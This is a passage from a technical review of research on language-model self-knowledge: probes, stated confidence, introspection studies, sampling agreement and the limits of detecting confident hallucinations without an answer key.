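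But truth isn't the only property on which the two versions can differ. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe for any such property can achieve the same low loss. When they added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each text, the search often found a probe for the word. When the prompts included the opinion of a character named Alice, the search could find a probe for her opinion instead of the truth. More unlabelled data wouldn't expose such a mistake, though an answer key would.

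Contrast-consistent search is also poorly suited to detecting ignorance, because it is designed to find what a model represents as true. When a model lacks a fact, the right output for both versions is about 0.5, which the second term penalises.

| Signal | What it is computed from | Answer key needed to compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | One answer's token probabilities | No |
| Semantic entropy | The meanings of several sampled answers | No |
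| P(True) | The model's verdict on a given answer | No, though marked examples improve it |
| P(IK) | A trained output that reads the question | Yes |
| Ordinary probe | Hidden states and labels | Yes |
| Contrast-consistent search | Hidden states for "yes" and "no" versions | Only to tell which end of the scale means "true" |

### How much do hidden states add?

A probe's AUROC can be high simply because some questions look hard, so the probe should be compared with a predictor that sees only the prompt or the output. Probes often do only slightly better than these predictors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the strongest prompt-based predictor, a difference within the noise. On obscure questions, which matter most for missing facts, hidden states did 2.5 points worse.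 The paper argues that hidden states must encode a refusal because the model produces it, but needn't encode correctness, which is "a relation between output and world."

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) finds somewhat larger gains. Adding hidden states to output-based signals raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a second task, where the output-based signals were already close to perfect, the gains were below 0.005.

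There are also other reasons to doubt that a model's hidden states contain much more information about correctness than its outputs do. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used only fifty labelled questions to compute a direction, the average difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers. It detected errors with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for token probability. The direction computed from science questions didn't transfer to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so there may be no single internal marker of correctness. The paper's newer title is *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that its conclusion has changed.

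These results support the view that hidden states carry information about a model's errors. For a small chat model whose stated confidence is useless, the hidden states are much more informative than that stated confidence. But much of the information in hidden states is also available from token probabilities or from the question itself.

### Signals that make a model decline

A probe can find a signal that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the signal inside the model and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

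In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's hidden state down into many features, few of which are active at once. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found features that became active for names of athletes, films, cities and songs the model could recall facts about, and others that became active for unfamiliar names. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat model decline questions about well-known entities, while strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, so chat training apparently made use of a distinction already present there.

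*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In this account, the model declines by default because a group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks a question. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer. If asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball". It declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, because nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features. When the researchers artificially activated the "known entity" features for Batkin, the model made up a sport for him.

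The circuit misfires when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model couldn't recall a suitable title. The birthdays invented for Adam Kalai may well have the same cause, since a model can read a lot about a researcher without learning when he was born. Familiarity with a person is a useful but imperfect clue to whether the model knows a given fact about them.

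More general confidence also seems to influence refusals. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gave four models SimpleQA questions with four answer options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline. Confidence in the first round predicted when a model would decline in the second. Its effect was about ten times larger than those of alternatives such as the question's topic and wording. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a "high confidence" vector to the hidden states made the model decline less often, and adding the opposite vector made it decline more often.

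The vector in this experiment may partly encode a tendency to decline, because the researchers built it by contrasting questions on which the best answer was far more probable than declining with questions on which the gap was small. They also left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined only 4% of the time, so the results may not apply to models that rarely decline. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that refusals are only a matter of phrasing. The confidence a model stated in a separate reply also helped to predict its refusals, even though it was worse than token probability at identifying errors, so the signals that drive refusals aren't necessarily the most accurate ones available.

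### Where does stated confidence come from?

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's stated confidence reflects any estimate of accuracy in its hidden states. In three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. For Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions and the confidence probe up to 85%, but their weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a good estimate of its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

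That cosine is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Two probes with perpendicular weights can also make correlated predictions, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. Miao and Ungar instead computed the directions for confidence and accuracy by taking the difference between the average hidden states for high and low values of each. With prompts that asked only for a confidence rating, the two directions were partly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so higher stated confidence went with hidden states typical of lower accuracy.

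Their practical results are more convincing. Adding a confidence vector to Mistral-7B's hidden states lowered its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to 23% or raised it to 99%, depending on the vector's sign. They then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to move the stated confidence on each question, which improved calibration by a factor of 4 to 7. The model therefore contained information about its own accuracy, but training the probe to find it required an answer key.

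In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked when a model forms the confidence it states. The model could work out a rating only when the prompt requests one, or it could form an assessment while processing its answer and retrieve it later. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a question and the model's answer, then a line break and a request for a confidence rating. A model's hidden state at any token depends only on the text up to that point, so the request cannot affect the state at the line break.

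Even so, the state at the line break affected the rating. When the researchers replaced it with the state from a question on which the model had low confidence, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. When they blocked the flow of information from the question and answer to the final token, about 10% of the ratings changed, no more than in a control. Blocking the flow from the line break to the final token changed about 21%. Most ratings still didn't change, so the line break can't be the only route, and the researchers describe it as the dominant pathway among several.

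The stored assessment reflects more than the token probabilities. The hidden state at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probability explained 10%. Kumaran and colleagues call the assessment a richer evaluation of the answer, but the stated confidence was slightly less accurate than average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

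These findings can be reconciled with Miao and Ungar's. A model can form a real assessment of its answer and report it faithfully, even if a probe trained with an answer key finds a better predictor of errors elsewhere in the hidden states. Miao and Ungar also used much smaller models, which had to rate themselves either before answering or in the same reply, whereas Gemma 3 27B rated an answer that was already in its context.

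### Can a model read itself better than an outsider could?

A model's confidence may track its errors only because it reflects how hard questions are in general. Anyone can tell that a question about the founding date of a small Colombian municipality is hard without knowing anything about the model. Learning which facts a particular model lacks requires a signal that carries information beyond general difficulty.

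Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, using the trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only A could answer and 41% on those that only B could answer. Model B's averages were 41% and 48%. Each model's signal was partly specific to that model, but the difference was only about 6 points.

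They also trained each model to predict the other's knowledge. After training, model A predicted what B knew with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.87 for B itself. The two models predicted what A knew equally well. Another model with access to a model's marked answers could therefore predict its knowledge almost as well as the model itself could.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested a stronger claim, that models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outsider can't get from their behaviour. They trained a model to predict properties of its own replies, such as the second character of its continuation of a sentence, without writing the continuation first. Then they trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour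 correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better at predicting its own behaviour than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o's, with 49.4% against 36.6%.

More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's predictions of Llama levelled off at about 35%. In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. Its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, which memorised facts about itself would not explain. But models couldn't predict properties of longer replies, such as the main character of a story they would write. They were also no better than outsiders at predicting whether they would change an answer when a user questioned it.

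Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model could predict itself best without privileged access, because it resembles itself more closely than it resembles any other model. They tested 21 open models, including versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting values. For pairs of sentences, they measured which one a model assigned the higher probability, then asked it which was better English. The model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model, although privileged access should have produced a closer match. The same was true for a simpler task of choosing the next word.

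The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because only Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves. Before this training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common reply. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that another setting might give a positive result. But their criticism still applies to the study by Binder and colleagues, because GPT-4o and Llama are very different models and a nearly identical model would have been a harder comparison. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, takes a middle position. It accepts that models are better at modelling themselves, because they have access to their own learned concepts, but does not take this as evidence that they inspect their own processing.

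Later work has mostly used stricter tests. One earlier claim was that a model could report its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared such reports with the guesses of other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the reports followed the style of the text, so a model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared the self-descriptions of twelve models with a baseline built from other models' behaviour and found the descriptions largely generic.

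In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well or better, so the models may have relied on the input rather than on access to their own states. The same explanation could apply to much of the work on confidence, where features of the question predict errors nearly as well as hidden states do. Singh et al. also ask for evidence that a model represents its own internal states as such, which is a much stricter requirement. A system that reliably declines to answer when it lacks a fact would be useful whether or not it meets that requirement.

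Binder and colleagues note that their task also differs from knowing what one knows, because the second character of a model's reply depends only on the model, while whether the reply is correct also depends on the world. Even perfect access to its own answers would let a model report only what it is inclined to say and how strongly.

Current models don't seem to have even that much access in a form they can put into words. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger et al., 2025) asked models to summarise all the answers they might give to a question, for example by saying they are 75% sure of one city but consider two others possible. A second model then predicted missing words in fresh answers, once using the summary and once using 50 sampled answers. A summary scored higher the closer the two sets of predictions were.

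For most of the 16 ordinary chat models, a directly written summary of the model's possible answers scored no better than its single most likely answer, and reasoning first often made the summary worse. With Qwen2.5 72B, 36% of the summaries written after reasoning listed several possible answers when its sampled answers all agreed. Four models trained to reason did no better. On a scale where lower is better, Gemma 3 27B scored 100 with its most likely answer, 120 with a reasoned summary, and 96 when it sampled 20 answers and then summarised them. Sampling first helped nearly every model, so the models could describe the spread of their answers fairly well once they could see those answers.

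## What can a model's own samples reveal, and what can they not?

A model can't supply the facts it lacks by generating its own training data, but its samples can be direct evidence that it lacks them.

### The lesson concerns the model

When a question has only one correct answer, samples that disagree can't all be right. Six of the ten replies about the bridge gave the most common answer, 1931, so at least four must be wrong. If the most common answer makes up a share m of the samples, at most a share m of them can be right. A model can therefore produce the true label "at most 60% right" from its samples alone, even if it can't identify the correct year.

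If all ten replies gave 1931, the bound would be 100%, which rules out nothing.

A model's own token probabilities can be a good substitute for an answer key, and they require only one answer per question. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to say "I'm not sure" when the average log-probability of their answer was low, and to repeat their answer otherwise. For comparison, they trained the same models to decline questions that the models had answered wrong according to an answer key. They tested both versions on 700 new questions and detected no difference in error rates for any model when the two versions answered roughly the same share. Before training, 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were wrong. Of the answers it still gave after training, 16% were wrong when the training used token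 probabilities and 15% when it used the answer key.

Answer keys may still help despite this result. A test of 700 questions can miss a modest difference, and the trained models were very cautious, with Llama-3.1-8B answering 38% of the questions and Qwen3-4B only 9%. The key also corrected labels only on the training questions, so on new questions about different people and things, the model trained with the key probably had to rely on much the same internal signs of doubt as the model trained without it. Asaria and colleagues say the main weakness of their method is that it trains the model to repeat its confident errors.

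### Same samples, same label

If a label depends only on how far a model's samples agree, two questions that each get ten matching answers must receive the same label, even if one answer is true and the other false. This holds whether the rule that assigns the label is strict, lenient or learned by another network.

Taking more samples doesn't help either. Two worlds could differ only in whether the bridge opened in 1931. The model was trained on the same text in both, including a claim that the bridge opened that year, and it answers 1931 every time. Any label computed from the model to mark that answer right or wrong is the same in both worlds, so it must be wrong in one of them.

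In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) turns this argument into a theorem about calibration. If a model attaches 100% confidence to every answer, its expected calibration error is 0 when all the answers are right and 1 when they are all wrong. A method without access to the correct answers has the same data in both cases, so any estimate it gives is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. The theorem covers any signal derived from the model.

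Wang's conclusion that self-evaluation gives "exactly zero information about calibration" is stronger than the proof supports. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it allows for a world in which every confident answer is false. In practice, text about well-known matters is mostly true, and confidence and accuracy tend to rise together. They did in all three models Wang examined on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But a model can't learn from its samples alone how far to trust that tendency.

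*From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) makes a similar distinction for models that describe images. If two reports on an image disagree, at least one is wrong, so the error can be detected without labels. But outputs alone can't establish which report is right, because two different scenes can produce the same outputs. A second call to GPT-6.1 caught only 17% of GPT-6.1's misses, while a cheaper, different model caught 61% of them, though it flagged more items overall. A second model would probably help less with missing facts, since different models lack many of the same ones.

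### A hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each. It always gives the same right answer on 60 questions and the same wrong answer on 15. On the other 25, its answers are scattered, and the most common answer to each question is wrong.

Labels based on agreement help this model a good deal. It gets 40 of the 100 questions wrong if it answers them all, and 15 wrong if it learns to decline those where its sampled answers are scattered. Agreement has an AUROC of 0.81 over the full set, which looks respectable.

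But every remaining error is now one that the model repeats. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) describes the same shift in real models, where most of the errors left as models abstain more are confident ones. These are the hardest to detect with signals computed from outputs.

The samples agree perfectly on 75 questions, and 60 of those answers, or 80%, are right. Agreement labels all 75 with 100% confidence. The 15 wrong answers each add a squared error of 1, so the Brier score on these questions is 15 / 75 = 0.20. With an answer key, one can measure the true rate and lower the confidence to 80%. The Brier score becomes

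(60 × 0.2² + 15 × 0.8²) / 75 = 0.16

No single confidence value can give a lower error. Removing the remaining error would require a way to tell the 15 wrong answers from the 60 right ones.

| Confidence on the 75 questions | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on all, from agreement | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 80% on all, corrected with an answer key | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 100% on right answers, 0% on wrong ones | 0 | 1 |

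The same limit affects abstention. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.85. A model that answers whenever its samples agree answers 75 of 100 questions, gets 60 right and scores 60 + 25 × 0.85 = 81.25. The corrected model estimates its accuracy on those 75 at 80%, below the 85% needed to justify answering, so it abstains on all 100 and scores 85. It gains 3.75 points but loses 60 correct answers. A model that could recognise all its errors would answer only those 60 questions and score 60 + 40 × 0.85 = 94.

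Experiments on real models support this. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors based on agreement among samples with a detector trained on labelled examples of the same kind of output. The agreement-based detectors did nearly as well, so training on labels extracted little more information from the samples. A trained detector could do better when it also had a second model's answers.

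An answer key can do more when errors cluster by subject. Suppose 25 of the 75 questions are about bridges and include all 15 errors. The key would then show that unanimous answers are right 40% of the time on bridges and always right elsewhere. Using these two rates lowers the Brier score to 0.08 and raises the AUROC to 0.92, but the improvement comes entirely from the key and the question's subject, not from agreement.

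*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a model is to be right partly from its record on past tasks. The method finds 50 similar tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, then combines the model's accuracy on them with a revised estimate from the model. On a set of hard reasoning problems, this gave an AUROC of 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.60 for agreement among ten samples. The past tasks must be graded, so the method depends on answers from outside the model.

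### Can hidden states or another prompt help?

The 15 repeated errors may differ from the 60 right answers in ways that ten samples don't show. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.97 appears in all ten samples about 74% of the time. Reading the probabilities directly can reveal the remaining uncertainty. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that models gave a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement among ten samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the final layer's token probabilities, which reflects how the remaining probability is spread over other tokens, did better, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73.

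Changing the prompt can also make a model's answers disagree. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) added an expression of certainty or uncertainty to the prompt, which changed most of the wrong answers but left a large share the same. Among the answers that didn't change, comparing log-probabilities under the two prompts mostly did no better than chance at separating right from wrong, while entropy again did better.

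Hidden states contain more information than the probabilities do, but they may help least with the errors that samples don't reveal. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned, true or not. The paper separates errors with no basis in what the model has learned from errors that rest on a misleading association. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia is probably an error of the second kind. The paper found that the hidden states behind such errors largely overlap with those behind correct answers. Hidden states should therefore be most useful for detecting baseless guesses, many of which could be detected anyway because the model's samples disagree.

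Even when the hidden states for two unanimous answers differ, the difference doesn't show which answer is false. The argument about two worlds applies to hidden states too, since the model's internals are the same in both worlds. Finding out which internal patterns go with errors requires either an answer key or an assumption, such as that answers with lower probability are wrong more often.

### Can a detector learn from true statements alone?

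*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether any program could learn to detect falsehoods after seeing only true statements, modeling the problem as a game between a detector and an adversary.

The game starts with a list of possible worlds, L₁, L₂ and so on. Each is represented by the set of statements true in it, called a "language". The adversary secretly picks one as the real world, K, and also picks a set G of everything a language model might output. It then reveals the statements in K one at a time, in any order, as long as each one appears eventually. The detector can check whether any given statement belongs to any listed world or to G. After each revealed statement, it guesses whether G contains a falsehood, meaning a statement outside K. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some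 point on.

In their example, the statements are positive whole numbers and Lᵢ contains the multiples of i. Suppose K is the even numbers. Then G contains no falsehoods if it is the multiples of 4, but if it is the multiples of 3, it contains falsehoods such as 3 and 9. But true examples can never rule out a world that is too large. If K is the multiples of 4, the examples 4, 8 and 12 also fit the even numbers and the set of all positive whole numbers.

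A detector does exist for this collection, although Karbasi and colleagues say that none does. It tracks the greatest common divisor of the numbers revealed so far. Once i itself has appeared, that divisor stays equal to i, and the detector only has to search G for a number that i doesn't divide.

For other collections, detection is impossible. Suppose G contains every whole number, and either all of them are true or only those up to some limit. The adversary reveals 1, 2, 3 and so on until the detector guesses that G has no falsehoods, as it eventually must in case every number is true. The adversary then repeats the last number until the detector guesses that G does contain a falsehood, as it eventually must in case the true numbers stop there. Then the adversary moves on to the next number. If this continues forever, every number appears, so G has no falsehoods, yet the detector never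 settles on that answer. The argument is a version of one E. Mark Gold published in 1967 about learning languages from examples.

The main theorem is that detecting falsehoods is possible for exactly those collections in which a learner can eventually identify K. If a learner can identify K, a detector can compare G with K, as in the method with the common divisor. The proof of the converse uses a detector to identify K. The learner discards any world that lacks a statement already revealed, then gives each remaining world to the detector as if it were G. The detector eventually flags any world that contains statements outside K, and the learner picks the first world on the list that has been neither discarded nor flagged. Since few collections allow identification from true examples, few allow detection.

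Labelled negative examples remove the obstacle. If the adversary has to go through all possible statements and mark each one true or false, the detector only needs to check whether any statement marked false is in G. It will eventually find a falsehood if G contains one, and it will never raise a false alarm. In the example with a limit, if the true numbers stop at 5, the label "6 is false" gives the detector enough information to decide without working out which world is real.

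The theorem is only loosely related to self-knowledge. It involves no prompts and concerns whether a model ever outputs a falsehood, which we can safely assume real models do. To abstain sensibly, a model needs to identify which of its answers are false. The game also sets no limit on how long the detector takes to succeed. The positive result is therefore weaker than it may sound, because the detector may have to wait for a label on the very error in question. In the example of the hundred questions, this would be like waiting for the answer key to reach one of the 15 repeated errors.

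The adversarial setting is another reason for caution. Karbasi and colleagues say that techniques like those in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) extend their results to randomly drawn examples. But the result still has to hold for every world on the list, however strange, whereas real facts follow patterns that a detector can exploit. Ordinary training text also contains some negative examples, such as articles that correct popular myths.

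In other respects the game is easier than learning from self-generated data. The detector has unlimited computing power and receives only true statements, while a model's own samples mix true and false statements without labels. The theorem supports the modest conclusion that a falsehood can be consistent with every truth a model has seen, so checking for consistency may never expose it.

### Is judging an answer easier than producing it?

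The best reply to this pessimism is that a model can judge its answers as well as count them. People often recognise a name they couldn't recall. If models are similar, their judgements could provide information that their answers lack.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) relate the two tasks mathematically. Their "Is-It-Valid" test consists half of valid statements from the training distribution and half of random errors. To use a language model as the judge, they accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

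generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V| / |E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the model and the training data in how much probability falls on the accepted statements. It is usually small after ordinary pretraining.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half of the test. Each error that the judge accepts has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that weight. The judge can also wrongly reject valid statements. If δ is small, the model gives the rejected statements about as much total probability as the training data does. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest must fall on errors.

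Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, cite this bound as theoretical support for training a model's stated confidence on P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct. But the bound doesn't show that a model has more knowledge when it judges answers than when it generates them. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. It rejects every date when judging, which makes it wrong on half of the test, and it is wrong 99.7% of the time when generating a date. Its generation error is almost exactly twice its judging error, although it has no knowledge of the birthday in either case.

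The test also uses random errors, whereas a model's own errors tend to be answers to which it assigns high probability. The wrong year 1931 had a probability of 0.6, far above the threshold for acceptance, so this judge would approve it. It would also approve all 15 repeated errors in the example. P(True) is a different kind of judge and might do better, but experiments would have to show that.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much accuracy improves when a model filters its own answers. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the same model score them, and kept those with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the bridge example, three of the ten replies are right. If the model kept those three and three wrong ones, accuracy would rise from 30% to 50%, a gap of 20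 percentage points.

The gap depended heavily on the task. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model solved 9% at first, and keeping only the answers it approved raised its accuracy by 17 points. Smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing, so even a simple check takes some skill. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the largest model got 41% right, but the gap was below 1 point at every size. *Mind the Gap* suggests that a model either learned the fact or didn't, and that judging adds little either way. Even on school mathematics, where judging did help, the gap fell nearly to zero after two or three rounds of training on approved answers.

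A model with a gap of zero on factual questions may still have self-knowledge, however. The gap measures whether a model can choose between its answers to the same question. A model that can't choose between 1928 and 1931 could still give both a low score, which would be enough to make it abstain.

Later work also found a gap between judging and producing facts that a model has seen only a limited number of times. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to judge statements about these facts before they could produce the facts. GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap on real basketball results from around 2013. It gave the right score for half of the games, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If those rates held for its own answers,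 keeping only the ones it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%.

They probably don't hold, because the researchers supplied the false scores. A model's own wrong answers are already plausible to it, so they are harder to reject. This may partly explain why *Mind the Gap* found so little on factual questions, although it also tested older models without chat training.

Models also judge answers poorly when they have seen too little about a fact. Frontier models could neither recall old lottery numbers nor recognise the right ones. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and continued training, the models gave the new answer but accepted the outdated one as correct too. More reasoning didn't reliably improve judging. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, declined most questions about poorly covered facts but was less cautious when judging statements about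 them.

A self-check is most promising where the question contains the information needed to check the answer, as in Sudoku, or where a model has seen a fact often enough to recognise it but not to recall it. If the training text never mentioned when a bridge opened, the model has no date to recognise, and disagreement among its sampled answers may be the best available sign that it doesn't know. If the text repeatedly gave the wrong year, the model is likely both to answer with that year and to judge it correct.

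## How many errors does a model repeat with full confidence?

In the example of a hundred questions, the model repeated 15 of its 40 errors in every sample, but that share was an assumption. Labels based on agreement will catch most mistakes without an answer key if real models repeat few of their errors, but will train a model to be confident in most of its wrong answers if it repeats most of them. Estimates of the share of errors that models repeat range from under 10% to about 70%, depending on the model, the questions and the sampling method.

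### Fifteen samples, one wrong answer

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took questions that a model got wrong under greedy decoding and drew 15 more answers to each at temperature 0.5. An error counted as self-consistent if a language-inference model classified all 16 answers as meaning the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise.

The number of errors that pass this test depends on the number of samples and the temperature. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9, three samples will all give it 73% of the time, but 15 samples will all give it only 21% of the time. *The Alignment Paradox* tested errors that Mistral-7B's chat version had made with high probability. Over ten samples, 83% of them persisted at temperature 0.5 and 44% at temperature 1.

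Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more, so repeated errors make up a larger share of their mistakes. For example, if inconsistent errors fell from 30 to 10 per hundred questions while repeated errors stayed at 10, the repeated share would rise from 25% to 50%. The counts don't show whether larger models keep the smaller models' repeated errors or replace them with new ones.

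### Agreement without accuracy

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to two hard tests. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME is a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Each run sampled 50 answers per question. The majority answer was more likely to be right when more of the samples agreed, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59.

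GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers on GPQA. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers matched, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini reached the same level of agreement on 62% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. GPT-4.1's overall accuracy was slightly lower than mini's, at 48% versus 52%.

These results call for caution, partly because the data came from 53 students on a graduate course who wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. Nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with one another more at equal accuracy, but the sample was too small to confirm that agreement was a worse guide to correctness for GPT-4.1. Some of the agreement depended on where an option appeared in the list. When Ding shuffled the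 options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions. A few questions also seemed ambiguous or mislabelled.

*The Alignment Paradox* attributes confident errors to the training that turns a base model into a chat model. It compared both versions of five open models on 22,267 factual questions and counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The base versions made between 38 and 104 such errors each, and the chat versions made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. The prompt format explains part of this, but chat versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors when given the same kind of plain prompts as the base versions.

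Only the direction and rough size of these results are reliable, because the paper's tables are inconsistent. Mistral-7B's chat version has 1,366 confident errors in one table and 1,630 in another, and the 35-fold increase is listed under a Qwen model in one and a Llama model in the other.

The paper also followed Tülu 3 through its training stages. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example replies, 621 after preference training and 852 after reinforcement learning with checked answers, the stage that also lowered abstention in AbstentionBench. Confident right answers became more common too, so the share of confident answers that were wrong rose much less steeply, from about 4% to 13%.

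### Does reasoning make wrong answers more alike?

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, both with and without reasoning before the answer. Each model uses the same weights in both modes, which avoids the differences in training data and size that usually complicate comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary ones. The tests use five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Including four other models for comparison, the study covers 74,944 samples, with eight samples per problem.

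Its main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same problem are identical. If n samples are wrong and n(a) of them give the answer a, the index is

C = Σ n(a) × (n(a) − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

Seven of the ten replies about the bridge were wrong: six gave 1931 and one gave 1934. The index is (6 × 5 + 1 × 0) / (7 × 6) = 0.71. If the seven wrong replies had given seven different years, the index would be 0, and the true year, 1928, would have won the vote with three replies.

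With reasoning on, the index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. Four of the ten differences were too uncertain to be convincing individually, so the main evidence is that all ten were increases. Reasoning also left fewer problems with errors to compare, and those problems may have been harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where both modes had produced at least two wrong answers, and the index rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems.

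Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The spread of wrong answers affects a vote mainly when fewer than half of the samples are right. On average, this was true of 37% of problems without reasoning and 14% with it, a drop by a factor of 2.7. The total number of repeated errors therefore probably fell, even though the remaining errors were more alike. The share of problems with mostly wrong samples fell least for the smaller model on GPQA, by a factor of 1.4, but the collision index there rose by a factor of only 1.2.

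Agreement remained a good signal in both modes, with an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.96 without reasoning and between 0.81 and 0.94 with it. Token probability was less stable. When Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals to the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the final answer counted as evidence that the answer was correct without reasoning, but as evidence that it was wrong with reasoning. One weight in a combination of overlapping signals is weak evidence, but anyone training on token probabilities, as Asaria and colleagues did, should check those probabilities separately on reasoning models.

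### A small model whose errors scatter

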